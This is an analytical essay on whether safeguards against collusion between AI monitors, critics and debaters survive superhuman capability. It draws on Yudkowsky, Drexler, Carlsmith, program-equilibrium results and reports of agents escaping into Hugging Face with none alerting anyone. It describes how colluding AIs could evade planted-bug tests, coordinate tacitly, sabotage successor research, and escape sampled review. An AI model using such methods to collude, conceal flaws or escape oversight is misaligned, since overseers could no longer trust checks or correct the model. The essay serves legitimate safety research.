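# Whether safeguards against collusion between AIs that check each other can survive superhuman capability

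## How AIs are used to check other AIs, and what collusion means

Companies that build and use advanced AI increasingly rely on one AI system to check another. For example, one model may write software while a second looks for faults in it, or one may act on a company's computers while a second reads the record of its actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. This protects people only if the checker reports what it finds. If the two systems work together to defeat the check, which researchers call collusion, the checker's approval carries no information. People may then be worse off than with no check, because they have stopped looking for problems themselves. Several safeguards against collusion exist, at least on paper, but it is unclear which would still work if the systems were superhuman, meaning well beyond the best human experts at the tasks that matter for the check,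 including strategy and deception.

Suppose system A writes a change to a company's payment software, and system B reads the change and approves or rejects it. An engineer sees only B's verdict and puts the change into use if B approved it. A is an untrusted system, meaning that nobody has verified its goals and it might act against the company. The engineer therefore needs to know how far B's approval can be relied on.

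### Why people hand the checking to machines

AIs are used to check other AIs mainly because they produce more work than people can readily review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The problem extends beyond AI companies. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers using AI produced 30% more code while the average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000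 developers, which showed that the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI.

More staff could in principle fix a shortage of reading time, but not a shortage of expertise. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them, bugs that its engineers had missed. This was a company's retrospective test of its own product, but it suggests that B can already catch bugs the engineer would miss.

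The problem in the A-and-B example also arises in real investigations. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR then had to work out what the agents had done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them. The investigators were left unsure whether that AI had told them the truth about the agents.

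People still review AI-written code, though. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and team leaders, reported by Inc. Russia, about 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote, yet 82% said staff still review most or all AI-written code by hand. Many of those reviews are shallow, as 58% said they follow only the general intent of the program. The engineer who sees only a verdict is therefore a simplification, somewhat ahead of common practice. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that practice should move in that direction, because agents can serve every purpose of code review and mandatory human review is a dead end. Thomas Cao of Tufts University worries instead that engineers who cannot check agents' work in time become "rubber stamps", as he told Cybernews in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*.

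### The main arrangements

A monitor is an AI system that judges or reports on the behaviour of another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, but its review arrived about 30 minutes after the session, by which time a colleague might have merged the code.

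OpenAI has since added more layers of checks. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes (small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity), followed by reviewer models, then investigating agents that can call in a human. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test. The replay also helps show only whether monitors notice trouble, not whether they would report it if they had some reason not to.

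A critic reads finished work and lists its faults. B is a critic if it returns a list of bugs along with its verdict. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that the judge can follow an opponent who points out a flaw, even if the judge could never have found it alone. A would argue that the payment change is safe, and B would argue that it isn't. In mutual review, A and B take turns reviewing each other's code. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends something close to this, with Claude both giving and receiving reviews while engineers judge intent and risk. In that arrangement, A and B may be the same model.

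All of these arrangements need B to act against A when A does wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, points out that many promising safety methods rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. Debate is especially vulnerable to collusion, because if both debaters leave a flaw unmentioned, the judge has no argument about it to weigh. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) summarises economic research which found that cartels form more easily when a few parties meet repeatedly, can watch each other's behaviour and have much to gain together. Mutual review creates some of these conditions by design, since two systems that take turns reviewing each other meet repeatedly and watch each other's behaviour.

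### What counts as collusion

Collusion between AI systems is coordination, open or tacit, that defeats a check their overseers rely on. Other definitions are narrower. The one in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires secrecy and a benefit to the colluding parties at others' expense. That fits a price cartel well but fits oversight less well, since two systems could ruin a code review without hiding anything or gaining in any ordinary sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* leaves room for such cases. It may make little sense to ascribe intent to a simple system, and systems whose interests already match can cooperate against people's wishes without first overcoming a rivalry.

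Suppose A's change contains a harmful flaw and B approves it. Quite different histories could lie behind that approval.

In an **explicit agreement**, A and B exchange messages in which they commit to approving each other's work. They might do this in plain words or through a covert channel, which is a path for information that the system's designers did not intend. An overseer who finds and understands the messages has evidence of collusion.

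In a **tacit convention**, A and B exchange no messages. B sees the flaw, judges that A put it there on purpose, and infers that A was counting on B to stay quiet. Game theorists call this kind of convention a Schelling point, a way of acting that agents settle on without talking because each expects the other to find it obvious.

The closest real evidence comes from pricing software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical online marketplace in which each seller's agent learns that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. The agents all drift towards high prices without communicating, so an investigator would find no messages between sellers. Something similar may have happened in Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A study summarised in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found that adoption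 raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Collusion is inferred here from the margins, since nobody observed the algorithms agreeing on prices. Pricing agents also learn over many rounds of feedback, whereas A and B might have only one occasion that matters and would have to reason their way to the convention, which is much harder.

If A and B are copies of the same model, the disposition that led A to write the flaw may also lead B to approve it, even if B never thinks about A. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. B might also reason about its similarity to A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some decision theorists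 hold that a player facing a near-copy should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice, and B could approve A's flaw for that reason. Copies collude, in the sense used here, when they share a disposition to get harmful work past their overseers.

**Correlated errors.** A fails to account for a customer's payment arriving twice, and B, which had similar training, misses the problem too. Errors are correlated when two models make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Correlated errors can do as much damage as collusion, but neither system is trying to cause it.

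The engineer cannot tell these cases apart, because in each one she sees only that a flaw was approved. Idowu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to prove whether a language model agent coordinated on purpose or by accident. The remedies still differ. Cutting the link between A and B prevents an explicit agreement but does little about the other cases. Replacing B with another developer's model might help when A and B are copies of the same model or make the same mistakes, but it is much less clear that it helps when they follow a convention that any sufficiently capable system would find.

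Collusion also undermines the obvious way to measure how well a check works. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of A's changes contain a harmful flaw and B misses 10% of flaws. If the two failures are independent, the share of changes that are harmful and get through is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500. Shared blind spots raise that share, to as much as one in 50 if B misses everything A gets wrong. The company can estimate B's miss rate by planting known bugs of the kind A tends to make and counting how many B catches. But if a colluding B can tell planted bugs from a flaw that A put in on purpose, it can catch every planted bug and still approve A's flaw, so the measured miss rate puts no upper limit on how often B approves deliberate flaws.

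### What superhuman ability could change

That proviso concerns the AIs' ability, which also matters in other ways. A system that predicts the other one well can coordinate with it without sending a message. Two very able systems might also find ways to pass information that no designer thought to block. The engineer's one fallback in the example is to read a sample of the code B approved, which works only as long as she can follow it. According to an analysis by the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a safety organisation, reported by Help Net Security, reviewers who receive an agent's own account of its work already tend to go along with it. If no human could follow A's code, the engineer would have little besides such accounts to go on.

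A's reason to collude also depends on the stakes. A would gain very little from a flaw in payment software, but could gain a great deal from one in the code that trains the next generation of models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect capable AIs to collude. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website, argues that misaligned AIs would search hardest for a way to work together just before people succeeded in building an aligned superintelligence, because helping them succeed would mean giving up the last chance at the resources of the universe. This assumes that the AIs have far-reaching goals that conflict with people's, since higher stakes would not give them more reason to collude otherwise.

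Greater capability also helps an honest checker, because a more capable B finds more of A's flaws. The problem, posed as two questions on the same page, is whether a monitor can be smart enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches and also dumb enough that nobody has to worry about it colluding with that system.

### Two kinds of safeguard

One answer is to use a weaker model as B. The company has an older model review A's code, and trusts it because it is not capable enough to scheme. This is an ability-dependent safeguard, because it works only while B can still understand what A wrote. As A improves, the capability gap (the difference in ability between the system being checked and its checker) widens, and B's approval becomes weaker evidence that the code is safe.

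A guarantee is capability-independent if its proof assumes no limit on how capable the checked systems are. Suppose A must submit its code with a formal proof that the code never pays the same invoice twice, and a short program that people fully understand checks the proof line by line. Such a guarantee depends on soundness, which means that the checking procedure accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. For a line-by-line check, that probability is zero. Greater capability therefore doesn't help A get a false claim accepted, and because the program replaces B, A has no other AI to collude with. But the guarantee covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and it assumes that the checking program runs as written on a machine A cannot tamper with.

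Proposals for lasting safeguards include giving diverse systems opposed roles, using trusted weaker monitors, reading the systems' internal states, limiting the information they can exchange, and using proof systems like the one just described. For each, the question is whether its protection weakens as the capability gap grows and, if not, what other conditions it depends on.

Nobody has yet been able to test any of this on systems that are superhuman across the board. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the news site Axios in September 2026, the week the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model, that models were becoming superhuman at certain capabilities. Such capabilities can be narrow. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview, when asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, achieved an average 52-fold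 speedup. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But Anthropic also reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue. Claude Mythos Preview is roughly an early transformative system, able to automate much research and other work but not yet far beyond human experts.

Such systems can already coordinate in large numbers. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that more than 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned coordination around the Hugging Face attack and that none alerted a researcher, though by METR's count only about 700 joined the attack itself. Nobody had assigned the agents to check one another, so this was not a failure of mutual checking, but it weakens the hope that some agent in a large enough group will speak up. Investigators could read the reasoning the agents left behind, but that may not remain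 possible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

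## The claim that mutual checks work only for early systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people might get AIs to check each other for a while, but that the arrangement fails once the AIs are clever enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he says that schemes that play "different" AIs off against each other stop working when the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. A group of sufficiently intelligent agents can then probably act as a single agent, he says, even if people have given them opposing roles.

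Yudkowsky's example pairs a designer AI, which draws up plans for molecular machines and secretly wants as many staples as possible, with a checker AI, which reviews those plans and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can't work out what the checker wants, but it can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its plans. A checker able to verify that commitment has a strong reason to approve. For readers who dislike this sort of reasoning, Yudkowsky adds a simpler version in which the plans contain a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs, and a superhuman checker can see that it would.

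The same list says that people can't join such deals. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, it argues, the natural outcome would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because no human can reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a few children nominally governing a city of sociopaths. The children benefit at first because the sociopaths are split into factions that fight each other, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this could stay stable for long.

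Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument is much weaker for early systems. He writes that verifying the designer's commitment "excludes human-level intelligences", and he has since granted that people might manage to keep relatively weak AIs, trained by today's methods, from cooperating. But he doubts that AIs that weak could do anything that matters.

### How AIs could cooperate without an agreement

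The formal model behind the claim starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Say each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Two players who choose blindly both defect and get 1 each. (Cooperation here means cooperation between the AIs, so it is bad news for the engineer who relies on B to review A's code.)

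In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed this game so that each player submits a computer program, which can read the other player's program before choosing for its player. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone, even though they play only once and nobody enforces cooperation.

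This kind of cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone added a comment to one copy's code, the other copy would defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the first copy behaves.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that programs can cooperate without having identical code. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, and P would be true. Standard arithmetic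 can therefore prove, from the two programs' code, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb's theorem states that whenever arithmetic can prove a conditional of that form, it can prove P itself, so the proof exists. Provided that arithmetic proves no falsehoods, a FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The FairBots don't need to share a programming language or even a system of logic. They don't need unlimited computing time either, because a version that searches only proofs up to some large fixed length still works. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the construction again for its study of AI agents.

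A program can also cooperate without proofs. One design cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The occasional unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. A player who defects against it gets 4 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, or 1 + 3ε on average, which beats the 3 from cooperating only if ε is above two-thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, despite working on quite different principles. The program that recognises only its own copies does not cooperate with them. The result covers a single simple game, but it weakens the hope that AIs of different designs would be unable to strike a deal.

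Yudkowsky doesn't expect real AIs to exchange formal proofs. In his looser version, each AI imagines a range of minds the other might have, estimates how far those minds would cooperate, and cooperates itself if the estimate is high enough. A would put the flaw in its code if enough plausible versions of B would keep quiet about it, and B would keep quiet if enough plausible versions of A would cooperate in return.

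### When collusion pays

How high is high enough depends on the stakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two AIs can either collude with the other or report it to the people in charge. Colluding gains an AI s if its partner holds to the deal, and costs it L if the partner reports. Reporting earns it a reward r. If q is the chance that the partner holds, colluding is worth qs − (1 − q)L on average, and it pays when

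qs − (1 − q)L > r, or equivalently q > (r + L) / (s + L).

With a prize of 100, a penalty of 50 and a reward of 5, the threshold is 55/150, or about 37%. Increasing the reward to 50 raises the threshold to 67%.

| Prize s | Penalty L | Reward r | Collusion pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 37% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 100% (never) |

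In Yudkowsky's view, growing ability shifts most of these numbers in favor of collusion. AIs that predict each other better can be surer of their partner, so q rises. The penalty L falls, because it depends on people catching the AI and being able to act against it. The prize s grows with what the AIs could seize. People can counter the rise in q by planting flaws of their own, since an AI that mistakes a planted flaw for a real one and keeps quiet has no partner in the collusion and still incurs L.

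Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people can't keep raising the reward r to match s, the point at which no amount of trust between the AIs makes collusion worthwhile. In their city, the children own a chest of treasure and reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. The rewards work until the sociopaths can simply take the chest. If the chest holds 200 and two AIs could seize it and split it, s is 100 for each, and paying both of them 100 to stay honest would empty the chest.

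This argument is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that an AI always wants more. An AI with mostly modest or near-term goals might prefer a sure reward to a share of the universe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about rewarding AIs for cooperation, sees the most promise in short-term goods that an AI couldn't get sooner by taking over. He thinks the size of the reward is probably the hardest part to get right, and the AI also has to believe that people will deliver it.

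### Doubts about the argument

The payoff example has two stable outcomes whenever r is below s. If each AI expects the other to collude, both collude, and if each expects the other to report, both report. Both would gain from colluding, but that doesn't determine which outcome occurs. Even more outcomes can be stable if the players can read each other's programs. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation at 3 each and mutual defection at 1 each both qualify. An unequal outcome also qualifies, in which one player always cooperates and the other defects half the time, giving them 1.5 and 3.5 respectively.

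The staple-maker in Yudkowsky's example offers half the universe, but the checker might hold out for more, and a designer that foresaw this might offer less. Barasz and colleagues admit that natural relatives of FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems without helping to solve them. They also find it harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to divide a prize than two agreeing to cooperate, even if all three can read each other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

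These results show that collusion isn't guaranteed. Anyone relying on B's approval needs the much stronger assurance that collusion is unlikely, but an even split is a fairly obvious agreement for two similar AIs to reach.

The need for AIs to read each other seems the more serious difficulty. Barasz and colleagues, Yudkowsky among them, ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." They write that the most artificial part of their setup is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code, followed by computations that may be hopelessly long. Real AIs are also much harder to read than FairBot, because a modern AI's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and *AGI Ruin* itself says that nobody knows what goes on inside them. The argument therefore works only if AIs become much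 better than people at reading AIs. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that AIs might coordinate better than people by exposing their code to each other, but he adds in a footnote that this depends on the other AI understanding the code, which may itself be a hard problem.

AIs could rely on good guesses about each other, as Yudkowsky's looser version allows. How good a guess must be depends on the stakes. A vague sense that the partner might cooperate would be enough if the threshold is 10%, but probably not if it is 67%. Copies of the same model can guess most easily, since each can learn a good deal about the other by examining itself.

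People might be able to take part if they learned to read AIs as well as AIs do. Yudkowsky replies that they would then have no use for several AIs watching each other, since they could bargain with one, or build one that they knew would cooperate. But people might learn to read AIs well enough to notice a plot, though not well enough to certify that an AI is safe. In that case, several AIs watching each other could still be worth having.

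AIs also have reasons to distrust each other. Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one much as it threatens people. It may have different goals, it has a use for the same resources, and nobody, including the weaker AI, knows how to align it. He is writing about whether AIs would want to improve themselves, but his reasoning also applies to a monitor that is weaker than the system it watches. If B helps A take power, A may then take power from B too. Greater ability could even lower q, because a partner who is better at planning is also better at looking trustworthy and then breaking the deal. But Salib himself expects that a shared fear of more capable successors might lead AIs to coordinate to hold back AI progress, perhaps more easily than people could, partly because there would be so few AIs.

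Some critics go further and argue that the AIs would be enemies. They say that two AIs that want to remake the universe in incompatible ways are in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss, so any alliance between them is temporary and each is as likely to side with people as with the other AI. The reply is that incompatible goals don't make the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an AI that gets 1 if it ends up in control gets −1 if its rival does. Suppose it gets 0 if people shut both of them down. A coin toss for control is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so each AI would be indifferent between the toss and being shut down. But an AI that wants staples is no worse off if the universe fills with paperclips than if it stays in human hands. It gets 0 either way, so the toss is worth ½ and being shut down is worth 0. Both AIs therefore prefer to remove the people first and contest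 control between themselves later.

The critics answer that a shutdown of both AIs is too unlikely to matter in the long run. Without that outcome, the game does look zero-sum, and it becomes a contest among three parties, any two of which might team up. But if people have no real power to shut the AIs down, they also have little to offer as allies, and if they do have that power, the AIs have a common interest in taking it away.

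Developers could try to make two AIs enemies by giving one the exact opposite of the other's goal. Yudkowsky accepts that this might give one of them a reason to report the other, but he thinks it requires far more control over an AI's goals than present training methods provide. The critics reply that a goal is easy to reverse once you have it, for example by changing "make paperclips" to "prevent paperclips". That is true in principle, but nobody can yet confirm that a trained AI has the goal its developers intended, let alone its exact opposite.

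### What weak systems could be used for

If Yudkowsky is right that weaker AIs can be kept from colluding but superhuman ones can't, people would have some useful, more or less honest AIs for a limited time. He asks how people could use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, responds that AIs Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at tasks with a fixed budget of time and resources, such as engineering design, strategic planning, and exercises in which one team of AIs attacks a system and another defends it. He proposes using them to develop and build the physical basis for a world that is hard to attack. Because defenders would move first, they could gather enormous resources in advance and limit what a future adversary could obtain, so whatever stronger AIs later planned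 would have little effect.

Yudkowsky would rather build a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He still expects that to fail, but he considers it safer than a group of AIs that spy on each other, because spying requires thinking about other minds and deception. Drexler's plan also depends on building suitably limited AIs before less careful developers build a general one. One sceptic in the same debate doubted that anyone could do this unless they had about a hundred times the resources.

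*AGI Ruin* contains a more basic objection, that no plan can be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they carry it out. If people could follow every consequence of a plan, the AI that produced it knew little that they didn't. The objection is strongest against a single decisive act. Drexler's programme would presumably consist of many separate engineering projects, and people routinely test things they couldn't have invented. They can test whether a new sensor detects an attack, for example, but they can't test in the same way whether the finished defences would stop an adversary far cleverer than any they have met.

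Weak AIs may cooperate with each other if nobody prevents it, as the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack showed. Yudkowsky concedes that people could stop weak AIs from cooperating, but this would take some work.

Carlsmith's view falls between Yudkowsky's and Drexler's. He distinguishes controlling an AI's motives from controlling its options, meaning what it is in a position to do. An AI that never gets an option with a real chance of leading to takeover can't take over, whatever it wants. He finds it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another superintelligent agent. If so, the AIs that hold each other back could also take over together, and people would have to close off that option too. He complains that arguments like this have led the field to neglect option control, especially for AIs near human level or somewhat above it,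 where he thinks it is more useful.

He uses a small calculation to show what restricting an AI's options involves. Suppose people review one in every thousand of an AI's actions, and the AI needs five bad actions to escape onto outside computers. The chance that none of the five is reviewed is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5%. If it needed a thousand bad actions, the chance that none is reviewed would drop to about 37%, but an AI that took them all quickly might escape before anyone reacted. The share of actions people review and how fast they can respond therefore both matter.

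Carlsmith is pessimistic about safeguards against a full superintelligence. Such an AI could find plans that no human would think of, and some that no human would recognise until it was too late. He doubts that people could block these plans with help only from fairly weak AIs, and expects them to need help from more advanced ones, which might collude. On his view, people therefore have more options with early systems but face Yudkowsky's problem again with full superintelligence.

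### Handing over to better systems

Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to hold even if an AI is working against its overseers, themselves focus mainly on early transformative systems. The plan is to have those systems work on alignment while the safeguards still hold, then hand over to successors whose goals people have good reason to trust. Under this plan, mutual checks wouldn't need to survive superhuman capability, only to last until something better replaced them.

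By the logic of the payoff example, the early period is a good time to try mutual checks, because the AIs can't seize much, people can still impose penalties, and each AI is unsure of the others. Salib gives a reason the period might last a while. He predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to stop improving until they had solved alignment for themselves, which would give people a fair chance of solving it first. People could still lose that chance by building superhuman AIs directly. Progress in 2026 has shown no sign of such a pause, though developers still make most of the decisions.

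The same argument implies that the plan could fail, because an AI that doesn't want a more capable successor has a motive to spoil the research that would produce one. Salib suggests that it could do so by corrupting data, adding bugs or steering researchers into dead ends. Mutual review would have to catch this sabotage, but reviewing AIs that also don't want a more capable successor would have a common reason to let it through.

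Yudkowsky and Soares warn that collusion would be most tempting just before the research succeeded. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they liken the project to children asking sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. The payoff example shows how suddenly the AIs' behaviour could change. If q is 50%, L and r are both 50, and the prize is 100, colluding is worth 25 and reporting is worth 50, so the AIs report. If the prize then doubles to 200 because this is the last chance to get it, colluding is worth 75, so they collude. They trust each other no more than before, and the preceding months of honest reports gave people no warning.

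This assumes that the AIs know how close the research is to success. People could make this harder to judge by dividing the work into small pieces, none of them obviously decisive, though a capable AI might still work it out from the questions it gets.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if you can't get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help. That doesn't follow in general, since people have long used auditors to get dependable accounts from imperfectly honest bookkeepers. They raise a stronger objection when they ask what happens after someone catches an AI cheating. The company could retrain it, but *AGI Ruin* warns that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. People also don't learn how to build a much more capable AI that doesn't plot just by catching a moderately capable one in a plot.

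The plan therefore depends most on how people decide that the successor is fit to take over. If their main evidence is that the early AIs reviewed and approved each other's alignment research, they are relying on mutual checks when those AIs have the most to gain by colluding. They would be much better off with evidence that remains reliable even if every AI involved wanted to mislead them.

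## Drexler's proposal for using many different systems in opposed roles

Eric Drexler thinks people could get reliable answers from superhuman AIs even if they couldn't trust any single one. To do so, they would need many different AIs in opposed roles. Drexler (2019) made this case in a chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence* titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. He republished the argument in 2022 with an extra condition about communication between the AIs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) recalls that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

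The 2025 article includes the argument in a scheme that works much like a human organisation. AIs compete to propose plans and to find problems in them, and people use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other AIs monitor the budget and compliance with the rules, and report to people. In the payment software example, several models would each write a version of the change and others would look for faults in every version. The engineer would read the critics' reports before choosing, so she would no longer depend on B alone.

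Drexler grants that the AIs may be superhuman at answering questions and may lie in pursuit of goals nobody intended. But much of his argument depends on the assumption that people can control what information reaches each AI, in training and in use.

### Six conditions

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier and pairs each with an opposite that makes it harder. He also gives reasons why designers would want the conditions that make collusion harder even if they cared only about getting better answers.

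| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Why designers would want the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| Defectors | the plot works without some of them | one defector can ruin it | Varied critics catch more bad answers |
| Diversity | the AIs have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
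| Communication | any AI can reach any other | information flows through a few channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition | the AIs meet often and see each other's actions | each decides once and sees little | Fixed models without memory give stable results |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know how things stand | they lack shared knowledge that matters for strategy | Each AI needs only the information for its task |

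Repeated interaction matters because it lets AIs punish each other. If a critic reports another AI's flaw today, that AI may report the critic's flaws tomorrow. A critic that reviews one piece of code and keeps no memory of it has no such reason to stay silent. Designers can arrange this fairly easily, since a trained model doesn't have to keep learning while in use.

If a critic doesn't know who wrote the code, who else is reading it, or whether a flaw is a planted test, it can't tell whether keeping quiet about the flaw would help a partner or get the critic caught.

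Greater ability weakens some of these conditions more than others. An AI that reasons well enough can work out things people haven't told it, such as that other AIs are probably reading the same code, so gaps in its knowledge protect people less as AIs improve. People can still decide how many critics to use and how long each critic's memory lasts, at least while they control the computers.

### The arithmetic of defectors

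The first three conditions depend on each other. Suppose 20 critics see a harmful flaw, each has a 10% chance of reporting it, and one report is enough to expose the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%, so the chance of exposure is about 88%. If the critics are copies that in effect make one shared decision, the chance of exposure is 10%.

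| How the 20 critics decide | Separate decisions | Chance that someone reports |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 20 | 88% |
| In five groups of copies | 5 | 41% |
| All as one | 1 | 10% |

Even partial dependence between critics greatly reduces the chance of exposure. Suppose that half the time all 20 critics recognise the same convention and keep quiet, and the rest of the time each reports independently with a probability of 20%. Each critic still reports 10% of the time on average, but the chance of exposure is now just under 50%, and adding a thousand more critics would not raise it above 50%.

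The chance that each critic reports a plot also matters. If it drops from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent critics exposes the plot falls from 88% to 18%, and people would need about 210 critics to get back to 88%. More capable AIs might be both less likely to report and more likely to make the same decision as each other.

The Hugging Face attack, which no agent reported as far as METR could find, gives a rough idea of how low the chance of an AI reporting a plot can be. METR had data on 1,206 agents, three of which are on record considering a warning, according to the explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident*. If the agents had decided independently, zero reports out of 1,206 would suggest that each had at most about a 0.25% chance of reporting. Twenty critics with a 0.25% chance each would expose a plot about 5% of the time. But the agents probably didn't decide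 independently, and nobody had given them the job of reporting, which a critic would have.

Adding more AIs can also help the plotters. One reader of the 2022 version pointed out that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, depending on how many AIs a plot needs. If it needs any three willing AIs, and each has a 10% chance of being willing, the chance of finding three is about 1% among five AIs and 32% among 20. Adding more AIs therefore protects people only if a single defector can ruin the plot.

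Relying on critics' reports requires someone who can tell a true report from a false one. If each of 20 honest critics independently raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless changes, about 64% of harmless changes will draw at least one false alarm. An engineer then has to decide which alarms to believe, perhaps about code she can't follow. A critic can help by pointing to the exact line and showing what goes wrong, but some flaws are harder to demonstrate.

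### What the argument establishes

Drexler is careful about the logical form of his claim. The view he attacks is that superintelligent systems will always collude, however people arrange them. Write C(S) for "the set of systems S colludes". The two claims are then:

- The view he attacks: for every S, C(S).
- Drexler's claim: there is an S for which C(S) is false.

Drexler points out that critics don't answer him by describing some other set of AIs that would collude, because one set that wouldn't collude is enough to refute the claim that AIs always would. He wants an argument that covers all ways of combining AIs, or nearly all.

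Taken literally, Drexler's claim is very weak. Yudkowsky granted it in reply, since possible minds vary so much that there must be some set of 20 superintelligences in which one would betray the rest. He doubted that the betrayal would help people, and asked which minds people could produce with today's training methods before it was too late.

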